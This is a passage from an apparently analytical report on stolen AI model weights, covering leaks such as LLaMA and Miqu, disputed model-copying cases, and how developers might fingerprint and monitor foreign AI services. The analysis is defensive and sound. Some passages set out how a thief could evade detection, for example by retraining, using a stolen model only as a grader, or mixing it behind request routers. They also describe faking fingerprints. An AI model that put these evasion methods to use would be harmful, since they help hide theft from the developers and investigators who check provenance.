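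Distillation reduces the motive further. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which accused six Chinese companies of distillation, say it is the core of those companies' development strategy and saves them considerable time and money. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which by Raschka's measure was only 95 days behind at its release. It is hard to tell how much of that performance came from distillation, and Wildeford and Bearman call the general size of the effect "unclear and disputed".

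Neither substitute gives anyone a model that its developer has not released. Distillers need answers from the model, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If open models trail the best public model by *L* months, and a thief takes a model *t* months before its release, the thief's lead over free models lasts roughly

*L* + *t* months

If the lag is three months, a model stolen two months before release gives a lead of five months. If the theft happens two months after release, *t* is −2 and the lead is only one month. The formula assumes a constant lag and doesn't measure how large the advantage is while it lasts. Five months with a model that greatly speeds up research could be worth more than years with a slightly better chatbot.

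A spy agency may find even a released model worth stealing. If it runs its own copy, it doesn't reveal what it is working on by sending prompts to an American company, and the company can't cut off its access.

The motive to steal weights could also grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Lawfare mentions reports that Beijing may restrict exports of new open-weight models, which would leave countries such as Russia with fewer good free models to build on.

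### Which thieves need outsiders

The table ranks the five kinds of thief by how much their aims require them to expose the model, from most to least. The order is a judgment based on their motives, since there are no confirmed thefts to check it against.

| Thief | Who else has to see the model |
|---|---|
| Insider who leaks on principle | Everyone |
| Criminal group | Buyers, often strangers |
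| Company working with a state | Customers, if it sells the stolen model itself |
| Insider who sells the weights or takes them to a new employer | One buyer or employer |
| State service | Nobody |

An insider who leaks the weights on principle succeeds only if the model becomes public. Banerjee considers an ideological release very unlikely, but is writing about outside hacktivists, who would have to break in first, unlike an employee with legitimate access.

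Criminals would want money, and most ways of making it from the weights involve dealing with strangers. They could sell the file, rent out access to the model, or demand a ransom from the developer and publish the weights if it refused. A group that used the model only for its own fraud and hacking could stay hidden, but it would need servers capable of running the model.

The company comes in the middle because it needs customers but does not have to show them the stolen weights. It can sell a distilled model or use the original only to help its engineers. If it is impatient or short of computing power, it might instead put its own name on a retrained copy, which is quicker.

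An insider who sells the weights needs only one buyer, and both sides want to keep the deal secret. Whether the weights surface then depends on the buyer. An employee might instead take the weights to a new company, much as prosecutors say a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets. That company would face the same choice between selling the model and hiding it.

A state agency can get nearly everything it wants from a model that only its own staff can use, and it has the most to lose diplomatically if anyone finds out about the theft. A state that hacks to raise money would act more like criminals, and a state that gives the weights to its companies would share their need for customers.

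## When the weights are published

Publication makes a fingerprint check about as easy as it can be. Anyone can download the file, and the developer can compare it with the original for as long as it likes, without sending prompts to a foreign server. The thief can't alter or withdraw copies that others have already saved. Somebody will almost certainly look, because a powerful model from an unknown source attracts attention. The second and third factors in the product that gives the chance of identification are then close to one, so that chance depends almost entirely on whether the thief publishes at all.

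A leaker also has little reason to disguise the file, since a leak has an effect only if people believe the model is genuine. Someone who republishes another developer's model under a new name does have a reason to disguise it. There are public cases of undisguised leaks, and disputed or admitted cases of republished models.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to people it approved, who according to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* were researchers, government officials and members of civil society. On March 3, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, as The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* recounts. (A torrent lets people download a file from others who already have it.)

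The leaker posted Meta's LLaMA under its own name, so nobody needed a fingerprint to identify it, only a way to confirm that the file was genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared it with the official version and told The Verge that the two matched. He could do this only because Meta had already sent copies to people outside the company.

The leaker also left a clue to their identity. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, looked through the half-finished torrent and found a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours, but the weights kept spreading because the torrent was still running and Presser soon put up another copy. Presser thinks Meta could have found the leaker by looking up the link in its records. Because the identifying mark was in the link rather than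 the weights, a more careful leaker could have deleted it.

The four models totaled 219 gigabytes. According to Presser's notes to the download script *llama-dl*, the torrent ran at about 11 megabytes a second, so downloading the set would take roughly six hours. At that speed a two-terabyte frontier model would take about two days, which would not stop a determined group from spreading it.

The second leak was slightly harder to identify. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes the clues. According to the post, the model took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models, and one machine learning scientist wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".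 Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on smaller computers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess about three days after the files appeared. Slashdot dates his confirmation to January 31.

Mensch wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". The watermark probably existed, but it is unknown whether it helped Mistral identify the file or the source of the leak, although the case is sometimes taken as a success for watermarking. Mensch did not describe the watermark or say that Mistral had used it to recognize the file, and neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports an outside test of it. Mensch did know that the leak came from a customer's employee, which would fit a separate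 watermark for each customer. But Mistral had given this model to only "a few selected customers", and it could have asked them or remembered who had received the quantized version.

Mensch said Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public. Outsiders might therefore have been able to show, without Mistral's help, that Miqu descended from Llama 2 by comparing the files. Connecting Miqu to Mistral still required Mistral's own copy of the model or its confirmation.

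Mistral readily confirmed its leak. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face post, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to have the model removed. Meta asked for at least one copy to be taken down, according to VICE, but refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the leak was authentic. A developer whose secret frontier model appeared online would have more reason to stay silent, because by confirming the leak it would tell everyone that the file was worth downloading. It might run the fingerprint check within hours and never announce the result.

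### Published models under new names

In the next three cases, both the suspect model and the model it was allegedly copied from were openly available. None involves the theft of secret weights, but they are the closest thing to a field test of how people detect a disguised copy.

In May 2024 three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said it had cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. One user found that Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code once the names of the weights had been changed, which showed that the two had the same architecture. ModelBest found that Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips, and that it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. ModelBest's researchers had trained MiniCPM to read these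 characters using scans they had labeled themselves and had not released. Two of the students apologized and withdrew the model within about a week.

The bamboo characters were a natural fingerprint that only the victim was likely to think of checking. This kind of evidence alone would not rule out distillation, but together with the matching architecture and the students' apology, it left little doubt that the weights had been copied.

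The dispute over Huawei's Pangu did not end that way. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it changed across the layers of the two models. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, which the group took as evidence that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had used some open-source code but had not developed Pangu by further training another company's model. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then posted allegations of copying, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

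HonestAGI's method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, one for the spread of weights in each layer. That spread may well change with depth in a similar way in many models of similar design, so the correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models typically score. It would be strong evidence if they typically scored 0.2, but very weak evidence if they scored 0.9.

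### Why 96.8% similarity proved little

In a Korean dispute six months later, the accuser left out that baseline. Upstage, a startup, had released Solar Open 100B as its entry in a government program to build Korean models. KoreaTechDesk explains that entrants had to train their models "from scratch", starting from random weights and keeping traceable records. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters.

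LayerNorm parameters are scaling factors that keep the signals passing through a network at a manageable size. In these two models, each set is a list of 4,096 numbers, which normally start at one and mostly stay positive during training. Ko measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lists of positive numbers all point in roughly the same direction, so they score highly even if their patterns of highs and lows are unrelated.

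The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that in both lists the standard deviation is a fraction *c* of the average, and that the correlation between the lists is *r*. Then

cosine similarity = (1 + *rc*²) / (1 + *c*²)

If *c* is 0.18, two unrelated lists score 0.969 and identical lists score 1. On that scale, the 96.8% in the accusation is about what two unrelated lists would score.

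Sionic AI later corrected its own analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which repeated the comparison with two more models. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE is unrelated to the others, and INTELLECT-3 is a known descendant of GLM-4.5-Air. Sionic AI also subtracted each list's average before comparing, which turns cosine similarity into ordinary correlation and removes the effect of the numbers all being positive.

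| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's model looked more like a copy of GLM than Solar did. The layers did not line up either. In a copy, layer 10 should resemble the original's layer 10 much more than its layer 30, but Solar's layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 with the matching layers of GLM and 0.940 with the others. (Sionic AI gives the figure in its first analysis as 0.99, where the press reported 96.8%. Unrelated models can reach either.)

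The correction does not prove that Solar is original. INTELLECT-3 is a lightly retrained copy, and in most of its layers fewer than a tenth of the LayerNorm values had changed, so a correlation near one was expected. Much heavier retraining might lower the correlation. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm alone cannot show whether one model derives from another, and recommended methods that examine more of the model, such as HuRef.

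Upstage's stronger evidence was its training history. On January 2, according to Digital Today, it showed logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. The records showed the error rate starting high, as it does in an untrained model, and falling gradually during training. A company that had started from someone else's finished weights would find such a history hard to fake, though probably not impossible. Upstage's weaker argument was that the disputed parameters were only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. That does not follow, because Ko had not compared the rest.

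Ko apologized on January 3, explaining that the accusation had gone out before Sionic AI had finished checking it. The false match lasted only three days because both files were public, other researchers could repeat the calculation, and the accused company wanted to open its records. If a developer made the same mistake about a model that a foreign ministry runs in secret, correcting the mistake might take years.

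### Who would publish stolen frontier weights

An insider acting on principle is the most obvious person to publish the weights, but someone might leak them without a principled reason. The motives behind the LLaMA and Miqu leaks are uncertain, though enthusiasm alone seems to have prompted the Miqu leak.

Extortionists might also publish stolen weights. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to put them online if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). If a group made such threats with weights and never carried them out, its victims would soon stop believing it, so some of the threats would end in publication.

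But criminals may not be able to get frontier weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of December 4 that puts both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels of security. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates but not, reliably, a government's hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said its safeguards weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. If the assessments are right, the outsiders most able to steal a frontier model are government hackers, who have the least reason to publish it.

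Sophisticated thieves do sometimes publish what they steal. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA) and offered to auction more. The auction attracted very little money, and the group released further tools for free. One of them, EternalBlue, came out in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. Few targets are harder to steal from than the NSA, yet whoever had these tools gave them away when a spy agency could have kept using them in secret. At least one other group had already used some of them that way.

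Investigators authenticated the first batch with what amounted to fingerprints. The Intercept found a 16-character string in the leaked code that also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual that Edward Snowden had taken. The security company Kaspersky found that the tools implemented an encryption method in the same unusual way as earlier malware it had linked to the same source.

The case is a weaker precedent for model weights than it first appears. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Many analysts suspected Russia, but a disgruntled insider could also have supplied the files, and then the case would be little evidence of how states behave. If a state was responsible, its likely purpose was to embarrass the United States, and a state could publish a stolen American model for the same reason. But it would also be giving the model to its rivals and admitting to at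 least some of them that it had broken in.

A thief could lose less by waiting to publish. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013, so the thief may have held them for about three years. A stolen model loses its value faster than that, because free models are only months behind. A state could use one privately until free models had caught up, then release it and lose very little. That is speculation, but it means a model that hasn't appeared within a year of its theft could still appear later.

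### Why the known leaks give no rate

The public knows about LLaMA and Miqu because their weights surfaced, so the two cases can't show that escaped weights usually surface within days. Counting both as thefts, the public record would look the same whether they were the only two, for a surfacing rate of 100%, or another 18 stolen models were sitting on private servers, for a rate of 10%.

The speed of identification is biased in a similar way. Mistral confirmed Miqu in three days and the students withdrew Llama3-V in about a week, but the list would omit any republished copy that nobody suspected. The known leaks are also unusual because both developers had already sent the weights to outsiders. A model that only a few dozen employees can access has fewer potential leakers, and anyone who steals it is more likely to be a professional.

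The Shadow Brokers case has the same limitation. One example shows that stolen files can end up published, but not whether that happens in one theft in three or one in three hundred. Estimating the rate would require a list of thefts compiled without regard to whether the model later appeared, perhaps from breaches that developers report confidentially to a government, and no such list is public.

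## When the model is sold or launched as a product

A thief who sells a stolen model usually keeps the weights private and sells only access to the model's outputs. An investigator can then query the model at best, and how useful those queries are depends on the form of the sale.

### What an outsider can query

An open API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send prompts and collect replies automatically. It suits an investigator, who can write the whole prompt, repeat it as often as the service allows and sometimes see token probabilities. Even a text-only test with 30,000 queries would cost only $15 in prompts if each prompt is 100 tokens long and the service charges $5 per million tokens. Limits on the number of requests are a bigger obstacle than the price.

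A consumer app, such as a phone chatbot, returns only text. The operator may add hidden instructions, cap the number of messages, and let the model search the web. An investigator could type in ten secret prompts or twenty ordinary questions by hand, but not 30,000.

If the model is a feature inside another product, such as a code editor, the tester may control only part of the prompt. The editor might send the model the user's file along with pages of its own instructions, and show only the code that comes back. A tester could put a secret prompt in the file, but the editor might not display the planted reply. However, the editor runs on the tester's computer, so the tester can inspect the data it exchanges with the company's servers.

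If the model is sold under private contract to selected customers, only the seller and those customers can query it. Customers that run the model on their own machines also have the weights file, which is how an employee of a Mistral customer was able to leak Miqu. But customers don't have the victim's secret prompts and may not know that the model is stolen.

The thief's risk of exposure grows with the number of customers. For example, if each customer independently has a 5% chance of exposing the model in a given year, a thief with ten customers faces about a 40% chance of exposure that year (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

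The trade in hacking tools suggests how a private sale of stolen weights might work. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), between 2022 and 2025 an Australian named Peter Williams stole eight "zero-day exploits" (techniques for attacking software flaws that nobody has yet patched) from his employer, a US defense contractor. The United States sanctioned a Russian broker, Operation Zero, over the theft. Operation Zero openly advertised itself as a reseller whose customers included the Russian government, so anyone could know the business existed without being able to examine what it sold. A broker in stolen weights could operate the same way.

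### Composer 2 and the Kimi label

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. The launch post described it as "frontier-level" for coding but did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). By the next day, March 20, reports had identified the base model and Moonshot was responding to them in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

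A developer reportedly noticed an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API traffic. Published accounts are vaguer and differ on who made the discovery. eWeek says that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain them. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) says that the truth came out only after Kimi employees investigated the model. Both could be true, since Moonshot's staff had good reason to investigate once the name had appeared.

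There are also reports of a tokenizer comparison, but neither account mentions one, so it remains unconfirmed. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and different developers' tokenizers divide the same text differently. An outsider can compare two tokenizers without seeing either if the services report how many tokens each prompt used, as many do for billing. The tester sends the same varied texts to both services. Hidden instructions add a fixed number of tokens to every prompt, so the tester compares how the counts change from one text to the next.

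If the token counts agreed on a few hundred awkward texts, the two services would almost certainly share a tokenizer. A shared tokenizer would still be weaker evidence than a match in the weights, because Kimi's tokenizer is public and a company could use it while training a new model from scratch.

Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Composer 2 is therefore an example of an undisclosed base model, not of theft.

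Detection in this case did not require a planted fingerprint. The first clue was apparently a careless label in Cursor's own systems, which Cursor could have renamed before launch. A label is poor proof, because an engineer can give a model any name, but it gave people a reason to look. Cursor's admission then settled the matter and caused the company only some embarrassment, because it had a license. A company with stolen weights would be more careful about labels and much less willing to confirm what people had found.

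Without the label and the admission, identifying the base might have been hard. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, according to eWeek. The Decoder reports it as a quarter of the pretraining, the long first stage of training. If eWeek's version is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing for its own training as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5. Few of the models in published fingerprint studies have been retrained nearly that much. Composer 2 would make a good test case for those methods because its base is now known.

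### Sinovel's turbines and Ding's pitch

Two trade-secret cases show how the wish to make money from stolen technology can expose the theft. Neither involved model weights.

Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, was a customer of the American company AMSC, formerly American Superconductor. In 2011, Sinovel recruited an AMSC employee in Austria, who stole the source code for regulating the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid, according to IndustryWeek's *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets*. Sinovel then dropped its orders, and AMSC's code later turned up in Sinovel turbines. In January 2018, a federal jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets, the US Department of Justice announced in *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

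AMSC had an unusually good reason to be suspicious, because Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of its products and services and then stopped buying. Sinovel's turbines also made the copying easier to detect, because a turbine's control software is installed on the machine at the buyer's site. Someone with access to the machine therefore has file access, and can copy the software and compare it with the original. A company that sells a stolen model's answers over the internet never gives its customers the model itself, so the closest AI equivalent to Sinovel's turbines would be a server sold with the model installed.

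In the second case, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole documents describing chips and data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding made the main uploads, more than 500 confidential files, to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Ding first pasted the material into a notes app and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped the uploads escape immediate detection. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a start-up in Shanghai, Zhisuan, without telling Google.

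On November 24, 2023, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* quotes a company document from that month as saying of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google caught a smaller upload in early December, but closed the matter after Ding signed a statement that all the copies were gone. Its investigators searched Ding's network history and found the earlier uploads only after Google learned of the Beijing pitch on about December 29.

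The Wire China reports that Google learned of Ding's public presentation from an outside source, whom nobody has publicly identified. Google's software was recording about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's uploads had gone unnoticed among them for more than a year. The tip exposed them within days, shortly before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on January 7 with a one-way ticket.

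Ding was caught without anyone testing a Zhisuan product, after publicly claiming to be one of the few people in the world who could build such a system. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the documents to anyone, or had even opened them after uploading them. A developer's former employee who launched a suspiciously good model might attract the same attention. Before anyone tried a secret prompt on that model, the developer could check its own logs for signs that the weights had been copied.

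In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice: *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On August 20 the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the conduct would do so, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters: *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller: *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing in October (MLex: *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

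Ding's case is a poor guide to how a professional would behave. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more careful engineer could have left Google first, waited a year and said nothing about Google's platform on stage. Such cases would be much less likely to reach court, so thieves are probably caught through their ambition less often than the public record suggests.

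### Would a thief sell access?

Banerjee's argument that a thief could not profitably sell access depends mostly on price, and it is weaker than it looks because a thief has no training costs to recover. A thief can therefore run the model less efficiently than the developer and still break even. If the developer charges $10 for a batch of answers that costs $4 to produce, a thief whose costs were two and a half times as high could match that price without losing money.

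The developer could respond by cutting its price to $5, but its profit on each batch would then fall from $6 to $1. It would lose more from the price cut than from the thief unless the thief was about to take more than five sixths of its sales. Releasing a better model would make more sense, and the thief could not match it without stealing again.

A thief would find it harder to compete with subscriptions. The Decoder reports Cursor's estimate that a $200-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code can use about $5,000 of computing. The figure comes from a competitor and presumably describes very heavy users, but a thief might have to lose similar amounts to win those users. Cursor was reportedly losing money on its own consumer subscriptions and relying on business contracts to keep going.

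None of this matters much in a country where the victim doesn't sell its model, as Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. A thief's advantage there would last until domestic models caught up.

The legal penalties so far look small compared with the possible gains. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, according to the US Department of Justice. That is about 7% of the more than $800 million it had agreed to spend with the company. Sinovel was convicted seven years after the theft.

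Sanctions may worry a start-up more, because they can also apply to its investors. The United States first used its 2023 trade-secret sanctions law in February 2026, against Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In October it used the law against Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the investment firm that had backed Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. That could seriously hurt a company that wants American capital, but not one with state funding and customers at home.

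But a start-up has to impress investors, which usually means giving demonstrations, publishing test scores and letting people try the model. It also has to claim the model as its own. The Decoder suggests that Cursor kept quiet about Kimi because naming it would have meant admitting that Cursor could not build a frontier model itself. A company with stolen weights would have the same motive to launch the model under its own name, and a stronger motive to hide the model's origin.

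So Banerjee's claim is probably right for a state service and for anyone who would have to compete with the victim's subscriptions. It is least convincing for a company with a large home market that the victim does not serve.

### Products trained on a hidden stolen model

Even a company with such a market would probably find it safer to sell an open-weight model trained on the stolen model's answers than to sell the stolen model itself. At half a cent per thousand tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000. Because the company runs its own copy of the stolen model, it also gets the full token probabilities, and the new model can learn more from those than from text alone.

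The product would probably be worse than the stolen model, but it could be smaller and cheaper to run. Composer 2 shows there is a market for such models. Cursor trained it for coding alone and charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor also reported that it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own coding benchmark.

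If an investigator gets the product's weight file, perhaps because the company publishes it, a weight comparison would correctly link the product to the open model and not to the stolen one. The company could even publish this result as proof of its innocence. The result would prove that the product contained no copied weights, but the company could still have the stolen weights elsewhere.

The likely results depend on how the company used the stolen model:

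| What the company sells | Weight comparison with the original | Secret prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The stolen model, unchanged | Match | Planted replies |
| The stolen model after retraining | Probably a match | Planted replies, if they survived |
| Another model trained on its answers | No match | Almost certainly nothing |
| Another model whose answers it graded during training | No match | Nothing |

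Using the stolen model only as a grader leaves the least trace of it. The new model writes its own answers, the stolen model scores them, and training favors the better ones, so none of the stolen model's wording has to enter the product.

A product trained on the stolen model's answers could pick up phrasing or unusual mistakes that still identify the original model. These traces would not show how the company got the answers, because it could have bought them through the developer's own service. If 20 companies had trained products on the model's answers through ordinary accounts, one had used a stolen copy, and all 21 products showed the same traces, there would be only about a 5% chance, based on the traces alone, that any particular product came from the theft.

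A watermark might help distinguish the two routes. A developer can mark its model's text by slightly favoring certain words, using the software that picks each token rather than the weights. A thief who took only the weights would not have that software. A product trained on answers from the official service might therefore inherit faint traces of the watermark, while one trained on answers from the stolen copy would not. But a missing watermark would be weak evidence of theft, because the traces might not survive training, or the company might have reworded the answers first.

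Timing could be more revealing. If a product reproduced the peculiar mistakes of an unreleased model, the company behind the product could not have learned them through the developer's public service. If the developer could also rule out leaked answers from early testers and employees, it would have good reason to suspect a stolen copy, but it would need access to the company's private server to confirm this with a fingerprint.

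## What monitoring of foreign AI services can see

Cursor's use of Kimi became public because somebody noticed a label by chance. A developer worried about stolen weights could search more systematically by testing foreign AI services one by one and retesting them as they change. This search would cover only models that accept prompts from outsiders, and reaching a model on a closed network would require a spy or a hacker.

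### How a monitoring program would work

The monitor first needs a list of services. In China, companies have to register most generative AI services before offering them to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the register. The register listed 302 services at the end of 2024 and has grown since, so the examples below assume 1,000.

China's register of AI services covers only those offered to the public in mainland China, so it leaves out models that a company or ministry uses internally, systems sold under private contract, and services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. Many apps built on another company's registered model appear only in separate local lists. Most other countries have no such register, so a monitor there would have to work from app stores and the catalogs of companies that resell model access.

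Some of the targets' models can be checked without an account. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot publish the weights of models that American cloud companies also host, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The victim can download those weights and compare them with its own. Even if they are unrelated, a company's own service could be running a different model. To check the service, the monitor could run the published model on its own machines and compare its behavior with the service's. If the two behave alike, the service probably isn't using the stolen weights either.

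To test a closed service, the monitor needs accounts, preferably several and with no visible link to the victim. It makes sense to start with harmless prompts, because the provider can record everything the monitor sends. The test by Yang and colleagues needs only 20 ordinary questions, which would hardly stand out. Secret prompts are better saved for services that already look suspicious, because a provider that works out their purpose can block them.

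Each service needs repeated testing, because a provider can replace the model behind it without telling anyone. If keeping an account open and running the test took an hour per service each month, 1,000 services would need about seven full-time staff.

To confirm a match, the monitor could repeat the test from another account with new prompts, while the victim searched its own logs for those prompts in case the service was reselling access to the real model. The victim could also run the test on unrelated models from the same country for comparison. If the suspect still stood out, the next step would be to use the secret prompts.

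### Obstacles to testing

Many Chinese services ask for a mainland phone number, which a phone company has registered to a real person. Some block foreign visitors or offer them a separate version, which may run a different model. Terms of use often forbid automated queries and reverse engineering.

A developer could get around these barriers with false names and borrowed phone numbers, but it accuses distillers of much the same conduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts on the company's service. A developer that hoped to use the evidence in court would probably want it collected lawfully.

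Chinese services also screen prompts and replies for forbidden political content, often with software separate from the model. If a filter replaced an odd reply with a stock refusal, the monitor could not tell whether that reply was the planted one.

Hidden instructions from the provider can cause just as much trouble. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added such instructions to five models and checked whether three tests would still recognize the models. Two tests that rely on the models' text wrongly concluded that the provider had swapped the model, one in 67% of cases and the other in 53%. The same error that would lead a customer to falsely accuse a reseller would lead someone looking for stolen weights to miss them, because the stolen model would look like a different one. The problem depends on the method, and Yang and colleagues' test held up well against hidden instructions.

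The third test, which Wang and colleagues designed, made the error only 7% of the time. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways of adding a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. Twenty such tasks, repeated 50 times each, give a profile of the model's preferences. Hidden instructions seldom change which tool the model picks. Wang and colleagues also found that the test told apart all 630 pairs of different models they tried.

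That accuracy is a drawback in a search for stolen weights. The test checks whether two models are the same, and it counts a retrained copy as a different model, so a thief could evade it with a little retraining. The measurements behind it may still be useful, because the retrained models in one family, Hermes, stayed closer to the models they came from than to each other. Someone could perhaps use the same data to build a test of whether one model was derived from another.

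Services that route requests among several models can also make a stolen copy harder to detect. CNAS describes "token mixers" such as OpenRouter, which give customers access to many companies' models through one service and can send each request to the cheapest or most suitable model. A company could do the same within its own product. If only one request in ten reached the stolen copy, the ten-prompt test described earlier would succeed about 1% of the time instead of 94.5%.

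The monitor could send each secret prompt 50 times and count how often the planted reply came back. A copy that still had the reply would return it about five times in 50, far more often than an unrelated model would. But this would mean sending 500 strange prompts instead of ten, and the provider would be more likely to notice.

### Services that misstate their models

The name on a service is a poor guide to the model it runs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, which found that 11 behaved differently from the official versions. Some of those differences may have come from compression or hidden instructions. A 2026 audit of resellers found more blatant cases. It tested eight advertised models at each of three providers, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed an identity check. One service advertised GPT-5 but ran GLM-4-9B, a small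 Chinese model.

A Chinese service that advertises an American model at a low price is probably reselling access to the real model or substituting a cheaper one. It could also be running stolen weights, but that is the least likely explanation on present evidence.

A dishonest provider can also cheaply make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in several common fingerprint tests, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the imitation cannot be perfect, but testers with few queries and simple tools may not see the difference.

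A provider might fake a fingerprint so that customers mistake its model for a better one, whereas a thief wants nobody to recognize the stolen model. Fakes still matter in a search for stolen weights, because a model could match the victim's fingerprint without containing any of the victim's weights. A monitor that relied on one published test might then accuse an ordinary fraudster of espionage.

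### The token-count test

Counting tokens looks like an easy way to find leads, because the tester needs only the number of tokens that each service reports for the same texts, as in the reported tokenizer comparison for Composer 2. Chen (2026) tried this on 24 pairs of services in August 2026 in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*. Half of the pairs were models from the same product family, such as two sizes of Qwen, and half were from different families.

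Chen sent 30 texts, including Chinese, computer code and emoji, to both services in a pair and subtracted one service's token count for each text from the other's. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference. Two services with the same tokenizer should score 1 if their hidden instructions stay the same for every text.

In the 12 pairs Chen used to develop the test, the lowest score for a same-family pair was 0.79 and the highest for a different-family pair was 0.53. Chen therefore set the threshold at 0.725, and fixed it before trying the other 12 pairs.

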